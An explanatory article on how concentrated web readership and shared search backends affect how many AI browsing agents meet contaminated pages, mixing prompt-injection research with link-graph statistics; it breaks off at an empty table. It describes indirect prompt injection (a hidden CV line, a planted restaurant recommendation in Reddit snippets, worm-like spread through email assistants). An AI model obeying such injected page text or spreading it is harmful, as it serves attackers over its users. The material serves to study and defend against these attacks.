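# How popular web pages expose many AI browsing agents at once

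## Browsing agents, contaminated pages and what exposure means

A browsing agent is a system built on a language model that searches for and reads web pages, and may act on them, to carry out a task. Examples include a chatbot that looks something up before it answers, a "deep research" product that spends several minutes gathering sources for a long report, and a program that clicks through an online shop and fills in the order form. All of them take in text that strangers wrote. Most of this text is harmless, but some pages, called *contaminated pages*, carry text that misleads an agent or redirects it to a different task.

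Links and visits are concentrated on a small part of the web, and agents that use the same search service tend to open the same pages, so one contaminated page can reach many agents. The resulting harm is harder to estimate because it depends on four quantities that people often confuse: how many agents read the page, how likely the page is to be contaminated, how long it stays contaminated, and how often reading it changes what an agent does. For example, a famous page may have a huge number of readers but almost never contain bad text.

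### From a question to an answer

Google's documentation for developers who use its Gemini models outlines the process. An application sends the user's question to the model with a search tool switched on. If the model determines that a search would improve the answer, it writes one or more queries. The search engine runs them, the model processes the results, and the user gets an answer with links to its sources. In Google's example, the user asks who won Euro 2024. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and replies that Spain beat England 2–1, with links to sites the user did not choose, those of Al Jazeera and UEFA, European football's governing body.

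Agents repeat the cycle on longer tasks, and *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) describes this process formally. The agent splits the task into sub-questions. For each one, it reasons briefly, sends a query or opens a page, and adds the result to its history, repeating these steps until a stopping rule ends the loop. It then merges the partial results into an answer. Because each new action depends on the accumulated history, a bad page opened early can affect the agent's later queries as well as its conclusion.

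"Opening a page" means different things for different agents. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), the search tool returns only a title, an address and a short extract for each result. A separate browsing tool then reads a chosen page one segment at a time, takes notes on anything relevant to the query, and may stop before the end. The main model receives these notes instead of the page itself. Some systems in the survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) download a page and compress it, while others operate a full browser.

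Research systems that share a *search backend*, the index or service from which an agent gets its results, can still collect and read very different amounts of text. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions through three open systems with the same backend. STORM collected 28.4 different web addresses per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these systems make, so they worked from snippets of about 25 words for Reddit threads. When the experimenters supplied full threads, each system trimmed them. Co-STORM kept 1,000 words per turn of the conversation between its agents, and STORM kept 4,000 words. OmniThink cut pages into pieces of roughly 1,000 characters and used the three that best matched each section of its report.

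An agent can visit a page without passing all of its text to the model. The event worth counting is therefore *exposure*, which occurs when the agent takes contaminated text into its input, whether or not it then acts on that text.

### Stored collections and live search

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches documents when it receives a question and puts them in the model's input to help it answer. The term can include live web search, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as usually referring in practice to a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals. Software converts the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, and gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The owner knows what the collection contains, few people can write to it, and one question usually triggers one retrieval.

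An agent on the open web lacks those protections. Anyone can answer a forum post, and many wikis let anyone edit. The agent also sends several queries for each question, and nobody knows their wording in advance, so it is hard to predict which pages will come up.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a middle case. By default, it gets pre-indexed search results from a cache of web results that OpenAI maintains. Ordinary search indexes also lag behind the live web. If a vandal adds a line to a page and a moderator deletes it between two index updates, agents that rely on the index never see it. If an update falls between the edit and the deletion, the line stays in the index after the page is clean. Exposure therefore depends on how long agents receive the bad text, which may be shorter or longer than the time it spends on the page.

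### Why a model can take page text for an instruction

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as a single stretch of text, whereas conventional software can keep its commands separate from the material it works on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets form input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV that asks for approval, and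 the recruiter's CV-scoring tool may treat the line as an order.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in outside content that a model reads while doing its task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on working products, including Bing's chat service. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. The injection succeeds when the source influences the agent without any right to direct it. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself.

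Developers try to rank text by its source. Special markers tell the model which part comes from the operator, which from the user and which from a tool (a fetched web page counts as tool output), and some developers train their models to put operators above users and users above tools. But models learn this ranking only as a tendency, and it often fails. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources gave instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as different spellings for the same field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied only how each line reached the model. When two conflicting lines were in one message, models followed the first in between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.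 Every Qwen model usually followed later lines over an operator's policy at the start of the input, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly kept to the policy. At most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict.

The percentages come from mundane instructions in laboratory transcripts, so they do not predict how often a web page would take over a commercial agent. They do show that an instruction's position can matter as much as who sent it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds a reason inside the models, which identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when the marker around the text indicates a different speaker.

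### Instructions and false claims

A page can be contaminated without containing a hidden command or being part of an attack. For example, Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

In a simulation that left the live web untouched, researchers added a 12-word recommendation of an invented restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent Co-STORM then wrote a report that praised the restaurant and cited the thread. It had done roughly what its user asked by finding out what people recommend and summarizing it.

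A model that reliably refused to obey page text would be safe from injected instructions, but it would still repeat a false claim while carrying out its assigned task. To avoid that, it would have to judge whether the source is right, which is a much older and harder problem. Filtering out odd-sounding text does not help much. Zhang and colleagues tried three such filters and found that the planted passages read more smoothly than genuine posts, so discarding awkward prose would have removed the wrong text.

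Not every instruction is hostile. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found many that site owners had apparently written to keep AI scrapers away from their content or to catch bots. These instructions can still disrupt an agent that encounters them, so the pages containing them also count as contaminated.

### Counting affected runs

The *compliance rate* is the share of exposures in which the agent does, or repeats, what the contaminated text wants. With it, the four quantities fit into one product:

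**Expected affected runs = probability that the page is contaminated × agent reads per day × days it stays contaminated × compliance rate**

A run is one execution of one task. The probability is for one episode of contamination within a fixed period, such as a year. A read here means an exposure, so a visit does not count if the bad passage is dropped before it reaches the model.

Zhang and colleagues use the last step of this chain in their measurements. They saw the planted name in reports only when the search had returned the altered text, so the share of runs with a mention equals the share of runs exposed times the share of exposed runs with a mention. In one test of Co-STORM, 60.6% of runs were exposed and 50.6% of those mentioned the name, which gives 30.7% of all runs. Zhang and colleagues count a run as exposed when the search returns the text, which is slightly earlier than in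 the definition above. If the system then trims the text, the run still counts as exposed, which lowers the share of exposed runs that mention the name.

Here is an invented example with two pages, both of which have in fact become contaminated, so the probability is 1 for each.

| | Popular page | Obscure page |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads per day | 20,000 | 2 |
| Time until someone cleans it | 6 hours (0.25 days) | 1 year (365 days) |
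| Reads while contaminated | 5,000 | 730 |
| Compliance rate | 1% | 1% |
| Affected runs | 50 | about 7 |

The popular page has 10,000 times the daily readership but causes only about seven times the damage, because quick cleaning offsets most of the difference. The damage would have been equal if its editors had taken 53 minutes to clean it instead of six hours. The expected damage would also be equal if the obscure page were about seven times as likely to become contaminated. The web has vastly more obscure pages than popular ones, so comparing one page of each kind does not show where most of the affected runs occur.

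The number of reads can be much larger than the number of distinct agents. Twenty thousand reads a day might come from 20,000 people's assistants, or from a single monitoring program that reloads the page about every four seconds. The compliance rate is similarly ambiguous. A rate of 1% could mean that each read has an independent 1% chance of compliance, or that one agent in a hundred always complies and the rest never do. The expected number of compliant reads is the same either way, but when many agents run on the same underlying model, they may fail together. The actual number could then be close to zero on most occasions and very large on a few.

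Popularity raises the number of reads almost by definition. It may shorten the time to cleaning, since more people can notice the contamination. It could lower the probability of contamination, because busy sites can afford tighter controls, and Khodayari and colleagues did find injected instructions less often on top-ranked sites. But it could also raise that probability, because attackers want a large readership. Compliance has no obvious link to popularity. It varies with the model and the form in which the model receives the page. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injected instructions more often when the software had stripped a page to plain text.

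A crawl on a single day finds only pages that are contaminated that day, so it is far more likely to catch long-lasting cases than brief ones. Suppose one page in a thousand becomes contaminated each month. The crawl would find contaminated text on about one page in 30,000 if the text lasts a day, and on more than one page in a hundred if it lasts a year. The crawl's figure therefore already includes the effect of duration, and multiplying it by duration would count that effect twice.

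### Exposure and spread

In the cases described so far, contamination passes only from a page to the agents that read it, so the number of contaminated pages stays the same no matter how many runs a page affects.

A contaminated page can also reach agents that never visit it, if the agents that do visit copy its text elsewhere. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues compared this possibility to a computer worm. An email assistant that reads a malicious message and can also send messages might pass the instruction on to other people's assistants. They described a similar path through a memory that several applications share. On the web, an agent could spread the text by posting to a forum or editing a wiki that other agents read. The four-factor product then covers only the first round of exposure, and the total depends on how many more contaminated pages each contaminated page leads to. An agent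 that can only read and report to its user doesn't spread the text further, unless the user believes the answer and posts it somewhere.

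## How unevenly links and visits are spread over web pages

Researchers have measured links far more thoroughly than visits. A crawl records every link on the pages it fetches, but only those who run the website, the network or the browser have logs of visits. Studies of how concentrated the web is therefore usually start with *in-degree*, the number of links that point to a page. In-degree is a rough guide to how many people read a page, and it is very inaccurate for some pages.

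### Early crawls and the power law

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, argued that links on the web follow a *power law*. Their sample was small, about 325,000 pages from the University of Notre Dame. Under a power law, the fraction of pages with exactly i incoming links is proportional to 1/i^x, where the exponent x is a fixed number greater than 1. The smaller x is, the more common heavily linked pages are.

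A year later, *Graph structure in the web*, by Broder, Kumar and colleagues, reported the count for crawls by the search engine AltaVista. The crawl of May 1999 had 203 million pages and 1.47 billion links, and its exponent was about 2.1. Pages with 100 incoming links were therefore about 126 times as common as pages with 1,000, since 10^2.1 is about 126. This drop is very gentle compared with what would happen if links were placed at random, because then a page with a hundred times the average number of links would practically never occur.

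Such pages do occur on the real web. *Decoding the structure of the WWW* (Serrano, Maguitman and colleagues, 2006) compared four crawls from 2001 to 2004 and found exponents between 1.6 and 2.2. The average page had between 9 and 28 incoming links, depending on the crawl, while the most-linked page had between 195,000 and 1.3 million. In the crawl of Italian sites, the top page had about 48,000 times the average. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few items are large enough to hold much of the total.

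### Why new links go to pages that already have many

The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) notes that someone who writes a new web page will probably link to sites that are already well known. Popular pages therefore have more links and gain new ones faster. Barabási and Albert built a model on this tendency, which is called *preferential attachment*. The model starts with a few unconnected pages and adds one page at a time. Each new page brings a fixed number of links, and the chance that a link goes to a given page is proportional to the number of links that page already has. *The shortest path to complex networks* traces the idea to work by Yule in 1925 and Simon in 1955, and credits Price with applying it to growing networks in 1976.

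A short calculation shows how the rule produces a power law. Suppose each new page brings m links. A fraction b of them go to existing pages in proportion to in-degree, and the rest go to pages picked at random. When the web has t pages, it has about mt links, so a page with k incoming links gains on average bk/t + (1 − b)m/t links from the next arrival. For a well-linked page, the first term is much larger than the second, so its in-degree grows in proportion to t^b. A page that arrived when the web had s pages therefore has an in-degree roughly proportional to (t/s)^b. The number of pages with at least k links then falls as 1/k^(1/b), which is a power law with exponent 1 + 1/b.

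An exponent of 2.1 gives b = 0.91, so in this model about 91% of new links would follow existing popularity and 9% would go to pages at random. Chakrabarti, Joshi and colleagues (2002) note in *The Structure of Broad Topics on the Web* that the original model predicted too few pages with low in-degree, and that Pennock and colleagues fixed this by mixing preferential with random attachment. *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks* examined versions of the model without growth or without preferential attachment and found that the power law needs both.

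One weakness of the model is that it favors older pages very heavily. With b at 0.91, a page that arrived when the web was a hundredth of its present size would have about 66 times as many links as a typical newcomer. Yet young internet companies have repeatedly overtaken old ones, and Zheng (2011), in *Hidden Tree Structure is a Key to the Emergence of Scaling*, lists this among the objections to preferential attachment. Another objection is that the model seems to require information about the whole network, which nobody creating a web page has. Zheng proposes a different mechanism that produces the same pattern.

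Links are also concentrated within single subjects. Chakrabarti and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort pages into 482 topics and found that in-degree and out-degree followed a power law within many of them, much as they do on the web as a whole. A narrow topic therefore probably has heavily linked pages of its own, so an agent researching it doesn't escape concentration by avoiding the most famous sites.

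### Testing the power law on pages, hosts and domains

Early evidence for a power law came largely from plotting the number of pages against in-degree on logarithmic axes and looking for the straight line that a power law gives. Meusel, Vigna and colleagues (2015) objected in *The Graph Structure in the Web* that almost any distribution looks roughly straight on such a plot. They applied a formal test to the Common Crawl Foundation's public 2012 crawl, which had 3.5 billion pages and 128.7 billion links.

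The test fits a power law to the upper part of the data, trying every starting point for that part. It then measures how far the real data lie from the fitted curve and compares this with the same distance for artificial data drawn from a power law. The p-value is the share of artificial samples that fit at least as badly as the real data. The researchers reject the power law if the p-value is below 0.1.

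Meusel and colleagues ran the test on pages, hosts and domains. A *page* is a single document with its own address. A *host* is everything served under one full name, such as en.wikipedia.org for the English Wikipedia. A *domain*, by which they mean a "pay-level domain", is everything under a name that somebody pays to register, so wikipedia.org includes every language edition. To study hosts or domains, they merged the pages of each into one node and drew a single link from one node to another if any page of the first linked to any page of the second.

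Two other studies used the same kind of test. *Analysis of the Web Graph Aggregated by Host and Pay-Level Domain* (Funel, 2018) tested a 2017 Common Crawl graph with 1.3 billion hosts and 91 million domains. *BUbiNG* (2016), which describes a web crawler, tested a crawl of about a billion pages from the national domains of the European Union.

| Study | Crawl | Unit | Fitted exponent for in-degree | p-value | Power law |
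|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meusel and colleagues | Common Crawl 2012 | Page | 2.24 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Meusel and colleagues | Common Crawl 2012 | Host | 2.12 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Meusel and colleagues | Common Crawl 2012 | Domain | 2.40 | 0.43 | Accepted |
| Funel | Common Crawl 2017 | Host | 2.19 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Funel | Common Crawl 2017 | Domain | 2.21 | 0.69 | Accepted |
| *BUbiNG* | EU national domains 2015 | Page | – | below 0.00001 | Rejected |
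| *BUbiNG* | EU national domains 2015 | Domain | – | below 0.00001 | Rejected |

In both Common Crawl studies, a power law fits domains but not hosts. The European crawl does not follow this pattern, but it covers only part of the web. Even the accepted fits describe very little of the data. In 2012 the fitted tail consisted of domains with at least 3,062 other domains linking to them, which were 0.0148% of all domains, or about 6,400. In 2017 the tail contained about 18,000 domains.

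Those small numbers weaken the evidence that domains follow a power law. A test with few data points can miss a modest departure from the curve that a test with millions would detect. The rejected fit for pages in 2012 had about 14 million pages in its tail, so the power law has survived where the test was least able to reject it. Funel also could not rule out a *lognormal* distribution for domains. (In a lognormal, the logarithm of in-degree follows a bell curve, and the far tail eventually falls off faster than in a power law.) Meusel and colleagues leave open whether the domain is the right unit or whether merging the pages created the result.

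The crawls are imperfect samples too. A crawler finds pages by following links, so it is more likely to find pages that many links point to. Meusel and colleagues cite a proof that crawling alone could in principle produce a heavy tail. Their 2012 crawl reached about 18% of the domains registered at the time.

The exact curve matters less for exposure than this dispute might suggest. If it isn't a power law, preferential attachment loses some support, but the raw counts are still extremely uneven. About 40 million of Funel's 91 million domains had any outgoing links, and nearly one in three of those, 12.9 million, linked to the most-linked domain.

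### What grouping pages does to concentration

Merging pages can make the web look either more or less concentrated. On most sites, every page links to the front page, so the front page of a million-page site has about a million incoming links even if no other site links to it. *BUbiNG* reports a sharp step at 10,000 in the in-degree curve for a crawl of UK sites that stopped at 10,000 pages per host, and a step at 100 for a worldwide crawl that stopped at 100 pages per host. The top of the page ranking therefore mostly reflects how big sites are, not how many other people link to them.

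In the 2012 crawl, the ten most-linked pages included YouTube's front page and six more YouTube pages from the privacy, press and copyright sections. The crawler had collected some 113 million YouTube pages, which link to the site's legal notices even though few people read them. Merging pages into domains removes these internal links, and 5,000 links from one blog to the same newspaper then count as one.

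But grouping pages by domain also combines unrelated sites. Blogspot, one of the five most-linked domains in 2012, hosted huge numbers of separate blogs, and a link to any one of them counted for the whole domain. Someone who can edit one blog can't edit the others, so the domain's in-degree greatly overstates the potential reach of a single contaminated page there.

The same problem affects any figure for a site's share of traffic. Suppose YouTube received 10% of all web visits, spread evenly over those 113 million pages. Each page would then get fewer than one visit in a billion. In reality some videos would get far more visits than others, but we can't identify them from the whole site's share. To estimate exposure from one bad page, we need that page's readership. The domain's share is the right number only if the contamination covers the whole domain, for example because somebody has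 altered a template that appears on every page.

### Visits follow a different pattern from links

A site can have a very high in-degree, or number of incoming links, but few human readers. The fourth most-linked domain in the 2012 crawl, directly behind Wikipedia, hosts a small technical vocabulary for describing relationships, and pages link to it for technical reasons. The thirteenth was a Chinese government site that every Chinese website must link to. It ranked only 3,243rd by *harmonic centrality*, a measure of how few clicks separate a site from all the others. In the crawls described in *BUbiNG*, almost all the hosts with the highest in-degree were spam or service sites.

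Visits also seem to be heavy-tailed. Broder and colleagues mention several studies from 1997 to 1999 that found power laws in server logs and in records of users' page requests. They add that nobody had shown a fundamental relation between what people visit and what pages link to, though it was tempting to assume one. These logs are far too old to show what share of visits today's top sites get.

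PageRank, the measure on which Google's founders built their search engine, is one way to connect links with visits. It is based on a hypothetical reader who usually follows a random link from the current page but occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it. Meusel and colleagues found that PageRank for domains in 2012 had a tail exponent of 2.27, close to the 2.40 for in-degree. If people browsed this way, visits would be about as concentrated as links. But the Chinese registration site was also among the top 13 domains by PageRank, and a reader with a purpose would rarely go there.

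Unlike a person, a crawler that is building a copy of the web needs each page only once, so it has little reason to revisit a popular page during the same crawl. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described crawlers reading pages that people rarely visit. Crawlers favour large, well-known sites to some extent. Meusel and colleagues think the 2012 crawler went deeper into popular websites, and some crawlers fetch pages with high in-degree first. But this mostly affects which pages a crawler reaches before it stops, and adds few repeat visits to any one page.

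In an invented example, a website with a million pages gets half its requests from people and half from a crawler that reads every page equally often. Human visits are proportional to 1/rank, so the second most popular page gets half as many as the first, and the third gets a third as many. The crawler makes about one in 70,000 of the requests for the most popular page and 88% of those for the page ranked 500,000th. It makes more requests than people do for every page below about rank 69,500, which is 93% of the site. The top 100 pages get 36% of human requests and 0.01% of the crawler's, but looking only at total traffic would give a single figure of 18%.

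Browsing agents probably visit pages more like people than like crawlers, since they open pages to answer a particular question and many users ask similar questions. They find those pages through a search backend, so a site's share of the citations in AI answers is a better guide to how much agents read it than its in-degree. A crawler's visit can still affect agents later if its copy of a contaminated page ends up in an index or dataset they use.

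### Random and targeted contamination

The 1/rank pattern also shows how much damage a fixed number of contaminated pages could do. With a million pages again, the shares of reads must add up to 1, so each page's share is 1/rank divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, which is about 14.39. The top page gets 1/14.39 of all reads, or 6.9%. The first 100 terms add up to 5.19, so the top 100 pages get 36% of reads. The top 1,000 get 52%.

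These figures depend heavily on the assumed pattern. If sizes follow a power law with exponent x, the page at rank r has a size roughly proportional to 1/r^(1/(x − 1)), so reads proportional to 1/rank match an exponent of 2. The exponents measured for links are somewhat higher. If reads followed them, the top pages would get much less:

| Exponent | Top page | Top 100 pages | Top 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
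| 2.0 (reads proportional to 1/rank) | 6.9% | 36% | 52% |
| 2.1 | 3.5% | 22% | 36% |
| 2.4 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 12% |

All three are heavy-tailed, but the share of the top 100 differs among them by a factor of six, so knowing that readership is concentrated is not enough to estimate reach. The rest of the example uses 1/rank.

Suppose 100 of the million pages are contaminated at random. Each page has a 0.01% chance of being contaminated, so on average the contaminated pages receive 0.01% of all reads. Concentrated readership doesn't by itself change this average, even if one page gets nearly all the reads. A popular page accounts for more reads when it is contaminated, but there are few popular pages, so random contamination rarely hits one.

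Uneven readership changes how the outcomes are spread around the average of 0.01%. With equal readership, every draw of 100 pages reaches exactly 0.01% of reads. When readership is proportional to 1/rank, the standard deviation is 0.089%, about nine times the average. In roughly nine draws out of ten, none of the 100 pages is in the top 1,000, and the reach averages 0.0048%. In the remaining tenth of draws, it averages about 0.06%. About once in 10,000 draws, the most popular page is among the 100, and the reach is at least 6.9%. Somebody who watched for a few quiet months would probably underestimate the long-run average, because a large part of it comes from rare events.

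An attacker who can choose the top 100 pages reaches 36%, which is 3,600 times the average for 100 random pages. This is also the worst case for an accident that hits 100 pages. If all pages had equal readership, any 100 pages would reach 0.01%, whether or not an attacker chose them.

Real contamination is neither fully random nor perfectly aimed. The general rule is that the expected share of contaminated reads equals the sum, over all pages, of each page's probability of contamination times its share of reads. This can also be written as:

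**Expected reach = average probability of contamination + number of pages × covariance between a page's probability and its share of reads**

The covariance is positive if popular pages are more likely to be contaminated than others, negative if they are less likely, and zero if popularity makes no difference. The average differs from the random case only when the covariance is not zero.

If the expected number of contaminated pages stays at 100 but each of the top 1,000 pages is ten times as likely to be contaminated as any other page, the expected reach rises from 0.01% to 0.056%. If each of the top 1,000 is instead one-tenth as likely to be contaminated as any other page, the expected reach falls only to 0.0053%. The decrease is much smaller than the increase because 48% of reads go to other pages, and protecting the top 1,000 does nothing for those reads. Even perfect protection of the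 top 1,000 would lower the expected reach only to 0.0048%, provided the same number of contaminated pages then appeared elsewhere.

A bias towards popular pages can arise without any plan. Imagine a vandal who defaces whatever page he happens to be reading, and whose reading habits match everybody else's. His chance of hitting a page equals its share of reads, and the expected reach of one defaced page is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.79%. A page picked at random would reach 0.0001%. The vandal does nearly 8,000 times as much damage on average, simply because he goes where the readers are. (Squared sizes matter in a similar way to how easily an infection spreads through a network.)

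Only measurement can show whether the covariance is positive on the real web. Khodayari and colleagues found a lower rate of injected instructions on top-ranked sites, which hints that the covariance is negative, but their rate measures how often whole sites are contaminated. Calculating expected reach would also require knowing how many agents, rather than people, read each affected page.

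## Which sources search engines and AI answers select

A search engine may find thousands of pages that match a query, but an agent reads only a few of them. The ranking that picks these few largely determines how many agents read a given page. It also determines whether agents with similar questions all open the same contaminated page or different pages.

### PageRank and the cut at the top results

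Google's first ranking system relied on PageRank, the random reader's share of time on each page. The score of a page p is:

**PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)**

N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. The constant d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. Every score depends on other scores, so the software starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

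In a web of three pages, A and B each link only to C, and C links only to A. B has no incoming links and scores 0.05, while C has two and scores 0.49. A has only one, but it comes from C, so A scores 0.46. A single link from a prominent page can therefore greatly raise an obscure page's score.

PageRank is the same for every query, so search engines have to combine it with other signals. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional results as ordered mainly by relevance and authority, with some influence from recency, diversity and personalization. People rarely look past the first ten results, and often don't look past the first three, so a tiny difference in score between the tenth and eleventh results can cause a large difference in how many readers each gets.

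AI search systems select sources differently from traditional search engines. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems in September 2025. On average, Perplexity's Sonar used 14 web pages per query, while Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows above its results) used nine. A version of GPT-4o that always searched used four, and a version that could choose whether to search used fewer than one. Of the domains that AI Overviews drew on, 53% were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query and 27% were missing from its top 100. This is probably because these systems split a question into several searches, so a page that ranks 200th for the user's wording may rank second for one of those searches.

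### The dispute over search engines and popularity

In a debate among researchers in the 2000s, Cho and Roy (2004) argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* that search engines make popular pages even more popular. They reasoned that when search engines list well-linked pages first, those pages get more readers, some of whom add more links. In repeated crawls, pages that already had many links gained most of the new ones, and pages with few links gained almost none. In their mathematical model, a new page took dozens of times longer to become popular when people relied on search than when they followed links at random.

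The crawl data alone don't show that search engines were responsible, because preferential attachment predicts the same pattern on a web without them.

In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) calculated that if everyone browsed by following links, a site's traffic would be proportional to its in-degree (the number of links pointing to it). If everyone used search and always saw the most popular pages first, traffic would grow as in-degree to the power of about 1.8. In real data the power was about 0.8. A site with ten times as many links as another would get ten times the traffic under pure browsing, about 63 times under pure search, and only about six times in reality.

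Their explanation is that people search for many different things. A famous page can outrank an obscure one only if both match the query, and most famous pages don't match a specific query. The two studies are partly compatible, since Cho and Roy asked how fast new pages gain popularity, while Fortunato and colleagues asked how traffic was divided at one time. Agents often send longer and narrower queries than people do, so their traffic should be closer to what Fortunato and colleagues found.

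Recent comparisons of AI answers with traditional search mostly fit that expectation. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. They looked up each cited domain in Tranco, a public ranking of websites that starts at 1 for the most popular.

| Engine | Median rank of domains | Mean rank of domains |
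|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Google | 746 | 41,428 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |

Measured by median popularity, five of the six AI engines cited less popular domains than Google, but three of the six cited more popular domains than Bing. Whether AI search favors obscure sites therefore depends on which search engine it is compared with.

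Kirsten and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. In their data, 38% of the domains in Google's ordinary results were among the 1,000 most visited sites, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for GPT-4o with an optional search tool. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) counted distinct sources and found that ordinary Google search had the most within Tranco's top 10,000, while Gemini had the most outside it. AI search uses somewhat less popular sites than Google does, but it still draws heavily on well-known ones, since a median rank between 700 and 4,000 is very high on a web with tens of millions of domains.

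### Agents that share a search backend

Few companies run an index of the whole web, so many agents get their results from the same search backend. Gemini depends on Google's search backend, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues attribute some of ChatGPT's behavior to reliance on Bing. If a contaminated page ranks first for a query in a shared index, every agent that sends that query may receive the page, even if different companies built the agents.

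An AI system can use the same index as a search engine and still cite different sites. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with four AI systems on 1,000 requests for product rankings, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both lists. Gemini searched through Google, yet the domains it cited had an average overlap of only 11.1% with Google's top ten. The overlap was higher for Perplexity (15.2%) and Claude (12.6%). It was lowest for GPT-4o (4.0%), which shared no domains with Google for more than half of the requests.

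The overlap is larger when researchers pool the citations from many questions. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 domains that each system cited most. Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results overlapped by 68%, while OpenAI's search model overlapped by only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with Google's ordinary results. So two systems can rely on the same group of sites overall and still pick different ones for a particular question.

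Agents from the same provider choose much more similar news sources than agents from different providers do. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) compared how often 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity cited each news site. A score of 1 means two models divide their news citations among sites in the same proportions, and 0 means they cite no sites in common. Pairs from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different providers between 0.11 and 0.58. A bad page on a news site that one provider's models favor could therefore affect many of that provider's agents, while another provider's agents rarely encounter it.

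These differences between providers may not hold for harmful sites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues checked every domain in their results against 97 security vendors and found 439 that at least two vendors flagged as malicious. The most frequent tenth of these accounted for 59% of their appearances. The questions that returned malicious domains varied by engine, but when two engines returned malicious domains for the same question, the domains were usually the same. The average overlap was above 50% for 85% of engine pairs. The vendors were looking for threats such as malware, so the result may not extend to pages with injected instructions or false claims.

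### How concentrated AI citations are

Several groups have counted the links that AI systems display with their answers. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Žatuchin, 2026) has the largest 2026 count for a single set of questions, with 131,514 citations from answers in 12 languages about 66 brands, mostly from northern and central Europe. Of the 21,033 cited domains, 3,863 (18.4%) received 80% of the citations. Of the 23,399 cited hosts, 547 received half.

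Even so, 547 hosts is a lot for an attacker to contaminate. The ten most-cited domains together received 11% of citations, and Wikipedia, in first place, received 4.4%. The very top of the distribution is considerably flatter than it would be if citations were proportional to 1/rank, in which case the top ten would have received 28%.

Perplexity supplied 69% of the citations, so the totals mostly reflect which sources it cites. Žatuchin chose the brands and questions deliberately, and they aren't a representative sample of what people ask. Žatuchin also works for a company that makes tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

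Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, most of which people had originally asked chatbots. Each engine's 25 most-cited sites received 15.6% of Copilot's citations, 27.9% of Gemini's, 29.9% of ChatGPT's and 31.6% of Perplexity's. For all four engines together, the top 25 received 23.8%. Of all the sites cited, 59.1% appeared only once and 16.5% only twice. By calculation from these numbers, sites cited once or twice received about 22% of all citations, so agents that choose sources the same way would encounter them almost as often as the top 25.

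In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated the same 32 Swiss-German questions on four engines over about eight weeks. The questions covered running shoes, laptops, phone plans and selling a house. The study used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally citations were spread across domains. The coefficient is 0 if all cited domains receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one domain receives nearly all of them. Across combinations of engine and subject, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.83 and averaged 0.715. Citations were most concentrated on Google AI Mode, which averaged 0.78, and least concentrated on Perplexity, which averaged 0.67.

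News citations can be even more concentrated. Yang analyzed 366,087 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025, and 9% of them were to news sites. The top 20 news sites received 67.3% of the news citations by OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those by Google's and 28.5% of those by Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations by OpenAI's models.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of the top sites | Gini |
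|---|---|---|---|
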